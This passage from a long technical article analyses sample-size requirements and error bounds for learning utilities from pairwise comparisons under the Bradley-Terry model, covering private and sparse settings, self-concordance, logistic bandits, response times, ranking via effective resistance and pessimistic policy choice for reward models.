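Between 150 and 450 comparisons, the remainder accounts for most of the MLE's error. From 450 to 900, the MLE's error falls at about the same pace as its bias, and it nearly meets the Cramér-Rao bound only from about 1,650. The error of Firth's correction is comparable to the MLE's bias term alone between 150 and 450 comparisons, and approaches the Cramér-Rao bound beyond 450. The pattern was similar with 70 weights and for the worst compared pair. The method of comparison favours the MLE, because Li and Xu averaged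 the MLE's error only over the simulated data sets in which it was finite, but averaged Firth's over all 3,000.

In the flight survey, which has 24 weights, the MLE was finite in almost every simulated data set at 192 comparisons, but its error was still well above the Cramér-Rao bound. For flights to Washington, a few very large errors raised the root-mean-square error far above the median at sample sizes from 55 to 295. The remainder was the cause until about 250 comparisons. Bias was not, since it stayed below the bound throughout. With Firth's correction, the error fell steadily from 128 comparisons and nearly reached the bound at 576, the square of the number of weights.

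Another estimator can do better than the MLE at moderate sample sizes, at least in these simulations. Li and Xu conjecture that Firth's correction reaches the optimal rate with about d^(3/2) comparisons, but they know of no finite-sample error bound for it in high dimensions, whereas the constrained MLE has one.

### When the answers are private

The limits above assume that the analyst sees every answer. Some people may not want to reveal theirs, and Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2024), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, work out how much accuracy is lost by keeping answers private. In the stricter of their two settings, local privacy, each person randomises their answer before sending it. Changing the person's actual answer can change the probability of any given report by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy.

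The classic way to do this is randomised response, where a person reports their true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise. With ε = 1, 73% of reports are true, and with ε = 0.1 only 52% are. The randomisation multiplies any difference between two answer probabilities by (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is less than 1, so utility vectors become harder to tell apart. For comparisons near even odds, the information in each answer is multiplied by the square of this factor. To reach the same accuracy, the analyst then needs about 4.7 times as many comparisons at ε = 1 and about 400 times as many at ε = 0.1.

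Chowdhury and colleagues prove that for large n, no locally private estimator can have a worst-case squared seminorm error below the order of

d/n + d/((e^ε − 1)²n).

The natural estimator maximises the likelihood of the randomised reports, but their error bound for it requires ε > 2LB, so privacy must be weak. Otherwise the loss may lack the curvature that the proof needs. They propose a different loss, which takes e^ε/(1 + e^ε) times the usual loss for the reported answer and subtracts 1/(1 + e^ε) times the loss for the opposite one. This amounts to logistic regression with corrected answers. For ε = 1, a report of "first option" counts as 1.58 instead of 1, and a report of "second option" as −0.58 instead of 0, so the expected corrected answer equals the true choice probability. The new loss is convex for every ε > 0, and its minimiser's error matches the lower bound up to a factor that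 depends on LB.

If people trust the analyst with their true answers and want privacy only in the published estimate, the analyst can add noise once, to the whole loss. The extra error shrinks like 1/(εn), whereas under local privacy it shrinks like 1/(ε√n) when ε is small. Under this central form of privacy, the upper and lower bounds on the length of the error still differ by a factor of about d, and Chowdhury and colleagues leave the optimal rate open.

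### When only a few features matter

A restriction on θ* can also lower the minimax risk. The rate d/n comes from utility vectors in which all d directions matter. A person choosing a phone may care about price and the camera, and ignore a hundred other attributes. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, assume that at most k of the d weights differ from zero. The minimax rate in the squared seminorm then falls to

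k log(d/k)/n.

The logarithm appears because we don't know in advance which features matter, and the number of ways to choose k features from d grows roughly like e^(k log(d/k)). With 100 features of which 5 matter, k log(d/k) is about 15, compared with d = 100.

The MLE restricted to vectors with at most k nonzero weights achieves this rate. Computing it means trying every set of k features, and there are 75 million sets of 5 among 100. A practical alternative is to add a penalty β(|θ₁| + … + |θ_d|) to the loss. This keeps the problem convex, sets many weights to exactly zero and doesn't require the analyst to know k. With β proportional to √(log d/n), Yao and colleagues prove a rate of √(k log d/n) for any design, so halving the squared error takes four times as many comparisons. They prove the nearly optimal rate k log d/n under an extra condition, which is roughly that different sparse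 vectors give different answer probabilities. The condition fails if two features always change together, such as a flat's floor area and its number of rooms, because it is then impossible to work out from the answers which one the person cares about.

In simulations with 100 features, the penalised estimator had a smaller error than the MLE, especially when few weights were nonzero or comparisons were scarce. Yao and colleagues also trained the last layer of a reward model on 2,048 fixed features from the language model Llama-3.2-1B. Adding the penalty improved accuracy on new comparisons by at least 3%. The fitted model used about 4.5% of the features with 800 comparisons and 7.5% with 3,200.

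This is weaker evidence for sparse preferences than it looks. With 800 comparisons and 2,048 weights, some utility vector will almost always fit every answer, so the unpenalised loss has no minimum at finite weights, and any penalty might have helped. A comparison with ridge, which shrinks the weights without setting them to zero, would test whether sparsity itself helped. The number of features in use also rose from about 90 to about 150 as the amount of data increased. That could mean that many features matter a little, or that the penalty gets weaker as n grows.

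## How many comparisons are needed before the bound says anything?

A bound on the Σ-seminorm of the error is vacuous if it is above 2R, because the seminorm can't exceed 2R even before anyone has answered a question. Every allowed utility vector gives log-odds between −R and R on the compared pairs, so the log-odds from any two of them differ by at most 2R on each pair. The seminorm is a root mean square of such differences, so it is also at most 2R.

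### The vacuity test

The explicit bound is (1/γ)√((d + 2√(dt) + 2t)/n), where t = log(1/δ). It falls below 2R when

n > (d + 2√(dt) + 2t)/(4R²γ²).

A useful bound has to be much smaller than that. An error of 0.5 in log-odds turns an even split into a predicted 62%, and reducing the bound to 0.5 takes 16R² times as many comparisons. The table gives both requirements for δ = 0.05, calculated from the formula rather than taken from published results.

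| Weights d | R | Most lopsided choice allowed | n for a bound below 2R | n for a bound below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 88% | 150 | 9,800 |
| 10 | 4 | 98% | 1,350 | 345,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 99.995% | 33 million | 52 billion |
| 4,096 | 2 | 88% | 25,000 | 1.6 million |
| 4,096 | 4 | 98% | 217,000 | 55 million |
| 4,096 | 10 | 99.995% | 5.2 billion | 8.4 trillion |

The halved form of the bound needs only a quarter as many comparisons to fall below 2R. But 2R is a lenient standard, because an analyst who ignores the answers and sets every weight to zero has an error of at most R. Requiring the halved bound to fall below R gives the same figures as the fourth column.

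A data set of 100,000 comparisons is large for a reward model. With that many comparisons and 4,096 weights, the bound passes the test only if R is below about 3.4. This limit on R means that no allowed θ gives either response in a comparison more than a 97% chance of winning.

R covers every allowed θ, not just the true one, so if an analyst doubles B to be safe, R doubles too. Raising R from 2 to 4 this way multiplies the number of comparisons needed for a bound of 0.5 by 35, even though the person's tastes and answers haven't changed.

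### Why near-certain answers carry little information

The curvature constant γ is the variance of an answer with log-odds R. When R is large, people pick the worse option with probability close to e^(−R), so γ is also close to e^(−R).

Suppose two people answer the same question 1,000 times, one with log-odds of 9 for the preferred option and the other with log-odds of 10. The first has an 88% chance of giving the same answer every time, and the second has a 96% chance, so no method can reliably tell them apart from this data. Even in 100,000 answers, the first person would choose the less preferred option only about 12 times and the second about 5 times.

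Mingyu Chen, Yiding Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the exponential factor in many published guarantees to this flat part of the logistic curve. The proofs first bound the error in choice probabilities, which can be estimated directly from the answers, and then convert it into an error in utility by dividing by the slope of the curve, which can be as small as about e^(−R). According to the paper, these guarantees become vacuous once rewards are moderately large, and large reward gaps are common in practice, for example when a question has only one correct answer.

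### How much of the cost is real?

The explicit bound grows like 1/γ, but the large-sample error is at most √(d/(γn)), which grows like 1/√γ. The proof introduces the extra factor of 1/√γ, roughly e^(R/2).

For ten weights, the large-sample formula gives a root-mean-square error of 0.5 with at most about 380 comparisons at R = 2, 2,300 at R = 4 and 880,000 at R = 10. The bound requires 9,800, 345,000 and 52 billion comparisons, respectively. Failing the vacuity test therefore doesn't indicate that an estimate is bad. But the formula guarantees nothing at a particular n, so it can't simply replace the bound.

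The proof loses the factor because it makes two worst-case assumptions that can't both hold. It bounds the noise by giving every answer a variance of 1/4, as if every choice were an even split, but bounds the curvature by giving every answer a variance of γ, as if every choice were nearly certain. The same variance determines both the noise and the curvature, so the answers contain little noise where the loss is flat.

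The remaining factor is unavoidable for some sets of questions. If every compared pair has log-odds of R or −R under θ*, the Cramér-Rao bound equals d/(γn), so no unbiased estimator can do better. The example with log-odds of 9 and 10 shows that biased estimators are limited too, since no estimator can tell apart two people whose answers are almost always identical. *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits* (Jun, Jain and colleagues, 2020) also proves a lower bound with a factor of one over the smallest variance, for a family of problems in which an algorithm has to find the best option from yes-or-no outcomes.

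For the hardest questions, the number of comparisons needed grows like e^R, so the bound's e^(2R) is larger than necessary. For easier questions, the number can be much smaller. The Fisher information depends on the actual log-odds under θ*, and if most choices are close, a few lopsided ones make the estimates of the other weights only slightly less accurate.

### Self-concordance

To remove the extra factor, a proof has to compare the curvature at θ̂ with the curvature at θ*, without falling back on the worst value in the allowed set. A simple property of the logistic curve makes this possible. Let s(z) = p(1 − p) be the variance of an answer with log-odds z. Its derivative is s(z)(1 − 2p), so

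|s′(z)| ≤ s(z), and therefore s(z + h) ≥ s(z)e^(−|h|).

If two utility vectors give log-odds within 1 of each other for a comparison, the variances they imply for the outcome differ by at most a factor of e, whatever the log-odds are.

This is a modified form of self-concordance, a condition from convex optimisation that limits a function's third derivative in terms of its second. The logistic loss doesn't satisfy the original condition. *Self-concordant analysis for logistic regression* (Bach, 2009) introduced the modified form and used it to extend results from least-squares regression to logistic regression.

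We can put it into the proof of the error bound in three lines. Take one comparison whose log-odds change by h between θ* and θ̂. Averaged along the line between the two vectors, the variance of its answer is at least s(z)/(1 + |h|), where z is the log-odds under θ*. (*Learning What to Recommend* (2026) lists this inequality among its lemmas.) Since |h| is at most 2R,

(∇ℓ(θ̂) − ∇ℓ(θ*))ᵀΔ ≥ ‖Δ‖²_I/(1 + 2R), where ‖Δ‖²_I = ΔᵀI(θ*)Δ.

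As before, ∇ℓ(θ̂)ᵀΔ is at most zero, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

‖Δ‖_I ≤ (1 + 2R) ‖∇ℓ(θ*)‖_{I⁻¹}.

The gradient has covariance I(θ*)/n, so the expected square of the norm on the right is exactly d/n. Let γ* be the smallest variance of an answer under θ* itself. Then ‖Δ‖²_Σ is at most ‖Δ‖²_I/γ*, and

E‖Δ‖²_Σ ≤ (1 + 2R)² d/(γ*n).

This bound holds for every n. It has a factor of 1/γ* where the earlier proof has 1/γ², but it also has an extra factor that grows only like R².

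The new bound improves most on the halved bound when the analyst sets the limit R too high. If R is 10 but the true log-odds never exceed 2, the new bound on the mean squared error is about 4,200d/n, while the halved bound, d/(4γ²n), is about 121 million times d/n. If the true log-odds reach R, the new bound is better only for R above about 6.7. At R = 4 it is nearly six times as large as the halved bound, because (1 + 2R)² is 81.

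Bach's own result avoids the factor of 1 + 2R and needs no limit on θ at all. Applied at θ*, it states that if

‖∇ℓ(θ*)‖_{I⁻¹} ≤ √λ_min/(2X),

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of I(θ*) and X is the length of the longest feature difference, then a unique finite MLE exists and ‖Δ‖_I is at most 4‖∇ℓ(θ*)‖_{I⁻¹}. The left side of the condition is typically about √(d/n), so the condition requires n to be around 4X²d/λ_min.

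Suppose there are ten features and each question varies one of them by one unit, with a tenth of the questions for each feature. The condition then requires about 3,800 comparisons if every log-odds is 2, and 8.8 million if every log-odds is 10. With that many comparisons, the result limits the root-mean-square error in log-odds to about 0.63 in either case. The exponential factor is now in the number of comparisons needed before the result applies, rather than in the error bound, and it has fallen from e^(2R) to e^R.

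Ostrovskii and Bach (2018), in *Finite-sample analysis of M-estimators using self-concordance*, extend the approach to a wider class of estimators that minimise an average loss. Li and Xu also use it to guarantee that a finite MLE exists. They show that the estimated log-odds for each compared pair stay close to the true values, which keeps the Hessian comparable to its value at θ*.

### Variance-weighted confidence sets

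The new bound is on the average squared error. A bound that holds with probability 1 − δ needs a different tail inequality from the one in the original proof, because I(θ*)⁻¹ magnifies the noise in near-certain answers. At log-odds of 10, a choice of the lower-utility option is about 148 standard deviations from the mean, so the scaled noise is occasionally very large.

In *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020) proved a suitable inequality, which bounds the gradient in a norm that weights each observation by its variance. In a logistic bandit, an algorithm repeatedly chooses an option, such as an advertisement, and sees a yes-or-no outcome, such as a click. The probability of a click is a logistic function of a weighted sum of features, so the estimation problem is the same as for pairwise comparisons. The inequality gives a confidence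 set for θ* whose size in that norm is about √(d log n/n), with no factor of 1/γ. The set remains valid when the algorithm chooses each option based on earlier outcomes.

Weighted and unweighted sets differ most in directions where outcomes are nearly certain. A weighted set is wide in those directions, because the data contain little information about them, and narrow elsewhere. An unweighted set with radius proportional to 1/γ is too wide everywhere, including in directions with thousands of close choices.

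Faury and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total expected number of clicks lost by not always showing the best advertisement. Over T rounds and ignoring logarithms, earlier guarantees were of order (1/γ)d√T. Their first algorithm reduces this to d√(T/γ), and their second to

d√T + d²/γ.

In the second, 1/γ no longer multiplies the term that grows with T. The paper's example is a click rate of one in a thousand, for which 1/γ is about 1,000.

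This is consistent with the lower bounds for estimating utility, because regret depends on probabilities, and on the flat part of the curve a large error in log-odds barely changes them. For example, log-odds of 9 and 10 correspond to probabilities that differ by less than 0.01 percentage points. An analyst who only wants to predict choices can often ignore the difference, but it matters to one who wants to add up utilities or trade one feature against another.

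The weights depend on the unknown θ*, so they can't be computed in practice. *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits* (2024) takes the set of all θ whose loss is within a given margin of the minimum and uses self-concordance to enclose that set in an ellipsoid. The ellipsoid uses the variances at θ̂, so an analyst can compute it from the fitted model.

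Some later algorithms remove the remaining factor in R by spending the first rounds on exploration. *Enjoying Non-linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (2025) explores until any two utility vectors still in the confidence set give log-odds within 1 of each other. After that, self-concordance adds only a constant factor to the bound. But the exploration phase must have a length proportional to 1/γ, with a constant of 336², or about 113,000, before further factors for the number of weights. At realistic sample sizes, it would never end. The theorem shows how the bound grows, but it is no more usable as a numerical guarantee than the bounds in the table.

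### Finding good responses without measuring bad ones

When the answer to a pairwise comparison is nearly certain, each option can be compared with a closer rival instead, which isn't possible with clicks on a single advertisement. Mingyu Chen and colleagues use this idea to train language models on preferences that arrive during training. Earlier methods often compare a response from the current model with one from the original model. As training succeeds, the current model wins almost every time, and the answers no longer show how to improve it.

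The SE-POPO algorithm runs in about R_max rounds, where R_max is the largest possible difference in reward between two responses. Each round trains the model to beat a fixed opponent, and the trained model becomes the opponent for the next round. If the opponent's responses are far below the best possible ones, a model that wins clearly more than half the time must be better than the opponent by at least a constant amount. Each round therefore closes part of the gap to the best responses, and the algorithm never has to measure a large gap in a single step.

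Mingyu Chen and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed to get within ε of the best achievable reward is, up to logarithms and a term for the size of the reward class, of order

d · R_max⁷/ε².

This was the first polynomial guarantee of its kind, and it disproved a conjecture that exponential growth was unavoidable. A polynomial bound can still be large. At R = 10, R⁷ is 10 million, compared with about 22,000 for e^R and 485 million for e^(2R). Ignoring constants, R⁷ stays below e^R only once R exceeds about 21.5.

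Unlike the error bound, the theorem guarantees that the trained model gives good responses. It doesn't guarantee accurate estimates of the utility of bad responses, so it is compatible with the lower bounds above. Its main version also assumes that the choice probability itself is linear in known features. The Bradley-Terry model with a linear utility doesn't satisfy this assumption, although an appendix extends the result to more general models.

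In experiments with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, a reward model supplied the preferences in place of people. After three rounds, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3% on new prompts from the training distribution, compared with 72.4% for iterative DPO, a standard method without deliberate exploration. The difference is in the predicted direction but small.

A separate test varied only which model supplied the second response in each pair. After three rounds of iterative DPO, models trained on pairs of their own responses beat the starting model 91% of the time, compared with 89% when one response in each pair came from the starting model. According to the text, the gap in average reward was much larger. The rewards printed for the third round are higher for the models trained with the starting model's responses, but these values conflict with another table in the paper and appear to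 be swapped.

### Response times

People tend to decide quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the two are close, so the time a person takes can show how strongly they prefer the option they chose. Response times therefore provide information in the cases where choices provide almost none.

The usual model is the drift-diffusion model from psychology. A person looking at two options accumulates noisy evidence, and the total drifts at a rate v proportional to the first option's utility minus the second's. They choose the first option when the total reaches a and the second when it reaches −a. If the noise has variance 1 per unit of time and a = 1, the log-odds of choosing the first option are 2v, so the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The average decision time is tanh(v)/v, which is 1 when the options are equally good and falls towards zero as the difference in utility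 grows.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, build an estimator on the identity

v = E[Y]/E[T],

where T is the decision time and Y is 1 for the first option and −1 for the second. For a single question asked many times, the estimate of v is the number of wins minus losses, divided by the total time. Its large-sample variance is v/(n tanh v), which grows only linearly with v. The variance from choices alone grows exponentially.

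The next table applies the two variance formulas to a single question asked repeatedly. It gives the number of answers needed for a standard error of 0.5 in the log-odds, and shows decision times relative to the time for an even choice.

| True log-odds | Average decision time | Answers needed, choices only | Answers needed, with times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 38 | 21 |
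| 4 | 0.48 | 226 | 33 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 1,622 | 48 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 88,000 | 80 |

Real data sets rarely repeat a question, so an analyst can't average the response times for each one. Sawarni and colleagues first fit a rough utility and a rough prediction of the response time for every pair. They then refit the utility with a loss designed so that small errors in the two rough fits have only a second-order effect on the final estimate. For linear utilities, they prove that the final estimate's large-sample variance is never higher than that of the MLE from choices alone.

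That theorem doesn't specify how many comparisons are enough. If the rough fit comes from ordinary logistic regression, it may need a very large sample when choices are lopsided. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) comes closer to an answer. It gives a finite-sample result for linear preferences in which the error falls like 1/n, measured in a matrix norm suited to predicting preferences. It also applies the method to an experiment on choices between earlier and later rewards, where using response times improved predictions and changed the estimates of economically important parameters.

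The gains depend on measuring decision time accurately, but a recorded time also includes the time a person needs to take in the options. At log-odds of 10, the decision takes 0.2 units on average. If the recorded time includes another 0.1 units of reading that the analyst doesn't subtract, the simple ratio gives log-odds of 6.7 instead of 10. Sawarni and colleagues state that their loss is sensitive to such errors only to second order, but they treat reading time as known in their main analysis and note that it may vary with the text. Long responses from a language model are therefore harder to handle than the images in their experiments.

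People also differ in caution. A rater with a high threshold a takes longer on every question, and an analyst who assumes everyone has the same threshold will mistake this for weak preferences. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) allows utilities to differ between raters and uses response times to estimate the average utility across raters. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response time as a proxy for preference strength in reward modeling.

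### Comparing whole trajectories

In robotics and games, people often compare trajectories, which are sequences of actions, and R then grows in proportion to the number of steps H. With a limit of 1 per step, ten steps give R = 10, and estimating ten weights then takes 33 million comparisons before the bound passes the vacuity test.

The published guarantee doesn't show this growth because the trajectory lemma by Zhu and colleagues gives γ as 1/(2 + e^(−2HLB)), leaving out the term e^(2HLB). As printed, 1/γ is at most 3 for trajectories of any length. With the missing term restored, 1/γ is about 22,000 in the ten-step example.

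The worst case assumes that one trajectory is better at every step by the maximum amount. If the advantage switches back and forth, most of it cancels. For example, if each of 100 steps favours one trajectory or the other at random by 0.2, the log-odds could reach 20, but their typical size is 2. The variance of an answer is about two in a billion at log-odds of 20 and 0.105 at log-odds of 2.

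## What does the bound say about choices that were never compared?

The seminorm bound limits the average error over the pairs that people compared. An analyst usually wants to know about other pairs, such as two flats that have just come on the market or two responses that no rater has seen. The error for a new pair depends on how its feature difference relates to those of the compared pairs.

### The transfer rule

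Let w be the feature difference of a new pair. With Δ = θ̂ − θ* as before, the error in its predicted log-odds is wᵀΔ. The proof of the seminorm bound used the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to separate the gradient from Δ. The same inequality with w in place of the gradient gives the transfer rule:

|wᵀΔ| ≤ ‖w‖_{(Σ+λI)⁻¹} · ‖Δ‖_{Σ+λI}, where ‖w‖_{(Σ+λI)⁻¹} = √(wᵀ(Σ+λI)⁻¹w).

The first factor measures how well the compared pairs cover w, and a shorter length means better coverage. It depends only on the questions, so an analyst can compute it before anyone answers. λ can be zero if Σ is invertible. If Σ is not invertible, λ can still be zero when w is a weighted sum of the compared feature differences, with the pseudoinverse replacing Σ⁻¹.

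In the earlier example with four questions about rent and commute, the feature differences were (−1, 1), (−2, 2), (−3, 3) and (0, 2). The estimate (0.1, −0.1) had an error of (0.5, 0.5), whose Σ-seminorm was 0.5. The table shows the rule applied to three new pairs.

| First flat compared with the second | w | Length of w | Bound on the error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 cheaper, ten minutes further | (−1, 1) | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0 |
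| €100 dearer | (1, 0) | 1.13 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| €100 dearer, ten minutes further | (1, 1) | 2.07 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

If k of the n questions have feature difference w and no others bear on it, the length of w is √(n/k). So n divided by the squared length is the number of direct questions, meaning questions with that same feature difference, that would give the same coverage. With 100 balcony questions and 100 rent questions, the pair (1, 1), where the first flat has a balcony and costs €100 more, has length 2, so the data cover it as well as 200/4 = 50 direct questions would.

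The fitted weights in that example give this pair log-odds of 0.51 with a standard error of 0.31, so the 95% interval is about ±0.6. With R = 2 and the halved explicit bound, the transfer rule gives ±2.4. The second interval is much wider partly because it holds for every new pair at once. Its 5% chance of failure applies to the seminorm error alone, so the analyst can choose which pairs to examine after seeing the fit. The standard error is valid only for a pair fixed in advance, which matters when the analyst picks the option with the highest estimated utility.

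### Directions with no data

The regularised bound is no tighter, in a direction that no question covers, than the limit of 2B that held before anyone answered. This is true for every λ, including the one that Zhu and colleagues suggest. A vector of length 1 in such a direction has length 1/√λ in the inverse of Σ + λI. Multiplying this length by the bound cancels the λ in λB² and leaves at least CB, which is 2B when C = 2.

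Most new pairs differ partly in directions the questions cover and partly in directions they don't. In the earlier example, where every question trades €100 of rent against ten minutes of commute, suppose the new pair differs only by €100 in rent. Then w = (1, 0) splits into (0.5, −0.5), which the questions cover, and (0.5, 0.5), which they don't. The error from the first part shrinks as answers accumulate. The second part has length 0.71, so it can contribute an error of up to 1.4B however many answers are collected. With B = 1, an error that large can lead the model to predict 80% when the true split is even.

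### Rankings as electrical networks

For rankings, the physical counterpart of coverage is effective resistance. If each comparison is a one-ohm resistor between the two options compared, the effective resistance res(i, j) is the voltage difference between options i and j when one unit of current enters at i and leaves at j. It equals 1/n times the squared length of the pair's feature difference, measured using the pseudoinverse of Σ.

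The usual rules for circuits then apply. If people compare A with B 100 times and B with C 100 times, the resistance between A and C is 1/100 + 1/100 = 1/50, even though nobody has compared A with C. Adding 100 comparisons of A with another option D, and 100 of D with C, halves it to 1/100. Extra comparisons never raise a resistance. If no chain of comparisons links two options, the resistance between them is infinite.

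Combined with the seminorm bound, the transfer rule limits the error in a score difference to about √(m · res(i, j))/γ for m options. The factor √m is too pessimistic. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (2023) shows that the MLE's error for each pair nearly matches the Cramér-Rao bound, which depends on the resistance alone, but its theorem requires extra conditions on the graph that can be hard to check. Han and colleagues remove these conditions. If all scores lie within a fixed range, then with probability at least 1 − 1/m², the error for every pair is at most a constant times

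√(res(i, j) log m) + (log m)²/λ₂.

Here λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of nΣ, the Laplacian that counts every comparison. λ₂ is small when few comparisons link some large group of options to the rest. The theorem requires λ₂ to grow faster than (log m)².

The first term is specific to the pair, and the second is the same for all pairs. Han and colleagues use an example found by GPT-6 to show that the second term is sometimes necessary. Two options are never compared with each other, but each is compared k times with each of the m − 2 other options. Their true scores are log 2 and −log 2, and all other true scores are 0. For large m and k, the error in the estimated difference between the two scores is approximately normal, with mean 3/(4k) and standard deviation 3/√((m − 2)k). Adding more options reduces the noise but leaves the bias unchanged. With 2,048 options, the bias exceeds the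 noise's mean absolute value until k reaches about 200. Both are tiny by then, so the bias matters more for confidence intervals than for predictions.

Earlier bounds depended more heavily on λ₂. Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo (2021), in *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs*, give the example of a barbell graph, in which every pair within each of two groups is compared but only one pair links the groups. For this graph, their general bound guarantees that the largest error tends to zero only when there are more than order m⁵ log m comparisons. The bound from Han and colleagues needs only a little more than m³(log m)².

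Han and colleagues also tested the theory on 124,005 men's professional tennis matches played by 1,076 players from 1980 to 2024. About 89% of the possible pairs never met. They fitted scores to the real results, treated these as the true scores and simulated new results for the same matches 1,000 times. For 90% of pairs, the standard error of the difference in log-odds was between 0.15 and 0.45. For nine pairs they checked, four of which had never met, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference in 93.6% to 96.4% of the simulations. Since the simulated results follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the test shows that indirect comparisons can replace direct ones under the model. It does not show whether real tennis follows the model.

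### A small average error and a bad choice

Errors on uncovered pairs matter most when an analyst uses the estimate to choose an option. Zhu and colleagues show this with the four-option design from their convergence simulation, where θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Option | Features | True utility | Loss if chosen | Comparisons that include it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.0 | n − 1 |
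| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.1 | n |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Option 4 is the best, and nobody has compared it with anything. The only evidence on the first weight is still the single comparison of options 2 and 3.

Suppose n = 500 and the estimate misses the first weight by 2 and the second by 0.1. The Σ-seminorm of the error is only about 0.13, although its ordinary length is at least 2. Options 4 and 1 differ only in the first feature, and this difference has length √500 ≈ 22.4, so the transfer rule correctly allows for a large error, up to 22.4 × 0.13 ≈ 3.

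Suppose the analyst picks the option with the highest estimated utility. Option 2 beats option 3 with probability 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27. When it does, the estimated first weight is positive, because only that answer depends on the first weight and a positive weight fits it better. Option 1 then has a higher estimated utility than option 4, and option 2 has a higher estimated utility than option 3. The analyst therefore picks option 1 or 2 and loses at least 1. The average loss is at least 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27 for every sample size n ≥ 2.

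The paper's theorem states a loss of at least 0.1 for every n > 1, but the published proof covers only n > 500. The proof also controls the estimate of the second weight, which the argument above doesn't need.

### Choosing by the worst case

Zhu and colleagues propose a cautious alternative, pessimistic MLE. It chooses between policies, which are rules that pick a response for each prompt. Let φ_π be the average feature vector of the responses that policy π picks. The method has four steps:

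1. Compute θ̂ and Σ from the data.
2. Form a confidence set of all θ of length at most B with ‖θ − θ̂‖_{Σ+λI} ≤ f, where the radius f is the right side of the seminorm bound.
3. Score each policy by the lowest value of θᵀ(φ_π − v) over the set, where v is a fixed reference vector.
4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

Apart from the limit on length, the score has a closed form:

θ̂ᵀ(φ_π − v) − f · ‖φ_π − v‖_{(Σ+λI)⁻¹}.

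This is the estimated utility relative to v, minus a penalty for poor coverage. If the limit on length cuts off part of the set, the closed form is lower than the true worst case, but the guarantee below still holds.

The penalty applies to the average feature vector, so the analyst can't optimise each prompt separately. If policies can randomise between responses, φ_π is linear in the response probabilities and the score is concave, so maximising it is a convex problem.

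Write π* for the best policy and π̂ for the chosen one. The paper's Theorem 3.2 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

loss of π̂ ≤ 2f · ‖φ_{π*} − v‖_{(Σ+λI)⁻¹}.

For the proof, let U(π) be a policy's true utility relative to v, and W(π) its worst-case score. Then

U(π*) − U(π̂) = [U(π*) − W(π*)] + [W(π*) − W(π̂)] + [W(π̂) − U(π̂)].

The second bracket is at most zero because π̂ has the highest score. If θ* is in the confidence set, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ, no worst-case score exceeds the true utility, so the third bracket is also at most zero. In the first bracket, θ* and the worst θ in the set are each within f of θ̂, so by the transfer rule their utilities for π* differ by at most 2f times its length.

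The bound now depends only on the best policy's coverage, not on the chosen policy's. This isn't true when we pick the policy with the highest estimated utility. The loss is then at most f times the length of φ_{π*} − φ_{π̂}, which can be large whenever the chosen policy is poorly covered. A policy is also more likely to be chosen if its utility is badly overestimated.

### Why the reference vector matters

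Comparisons only determine utility differences, so the method has to measure each policy relative to a reference vector v. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with one prompt and two responses, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). All comparisons are between these two responses, so Σ's only nonzero entry is for the second feature. With v = 0, the first response has length √(1/λ + 1/(1 + λ)), which grows without limit as λ tends to zero. With v = (1, 0), the feature that both responses share cancels, and the length is at most 1.

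The paper states that subtracting v doesn't change the resulting policy. This is true if the analyst maximises estimated utility, because every policy's estimated utility shifts by the same amount, but not if the choice is pessimistic, because each policy has its own worst-case θ and v affects which one that is. The four-option example shows how much difference this can make. The next table uses 95% confidence, B = 2, n = 500 and the halved explicit bound with rank 2, so f is 0.76.

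| v is the feature vector of | Length of option 4 relative to v | Pessimistic choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 22.4 | Option 1 | 1.0 |
| Option 2 | 22.4 | Option 2 | 1.1 |
| Option 3 (v = 0) | 1.0 | Option 3 | 0.1 |
| Option 4 | 0 | Option 4 | 0 |

In each row, the method almost always selects the reference option. Changing the first feature adds a penalty of about 17, which is larger than the gain under any allowed θ. Changing only the second feature adds a penalty of 0.76, while the true gain or loss is 0.1.

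The paper suggests using the most common feature vector in the data as v. Here that is option 2, which appears in every comparison and is the worst of the four. Pessimistic choice then loses 1.1, about four times the average loss from picking the highest estimated utility. This is consistent with the theorem, because the bound is also large when option 4 has length 22.4. But choosing v this way can make pessimistic choice worse than simply picking the highest estimated utility.

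A better rule, which follows from the proof, is to set v to the average feature vector of an available policy, called the reference policy. The reference policy's score is then exactly zero, so the chosen policy's score is at least zero. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the reference policy. Developers who already have a language model they trust could use its average features as v. This choice of v also cancels features that depend only on the prompt.

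### The simulation and the lower bound

Zhu and colleagues also compared the two methods in their convergence simulation, which went up to n = 500. The loss from picking the highest estimated utility didn't fall as n grew, while the loss from pessimistic choice tended to zero.

With v = 0, as in the paper's proof, the radius above wouldn't produce that result. The method would pick option 3 and lose 0.1 throughout this range, and would switch to option 4 only at about 29,000 comparisons, when the penalty falls below 0.1. If the simulation also used v = 0, its radius must have been much smaller than the proof supports. The paper's account of the experiment doesn't give the radius.

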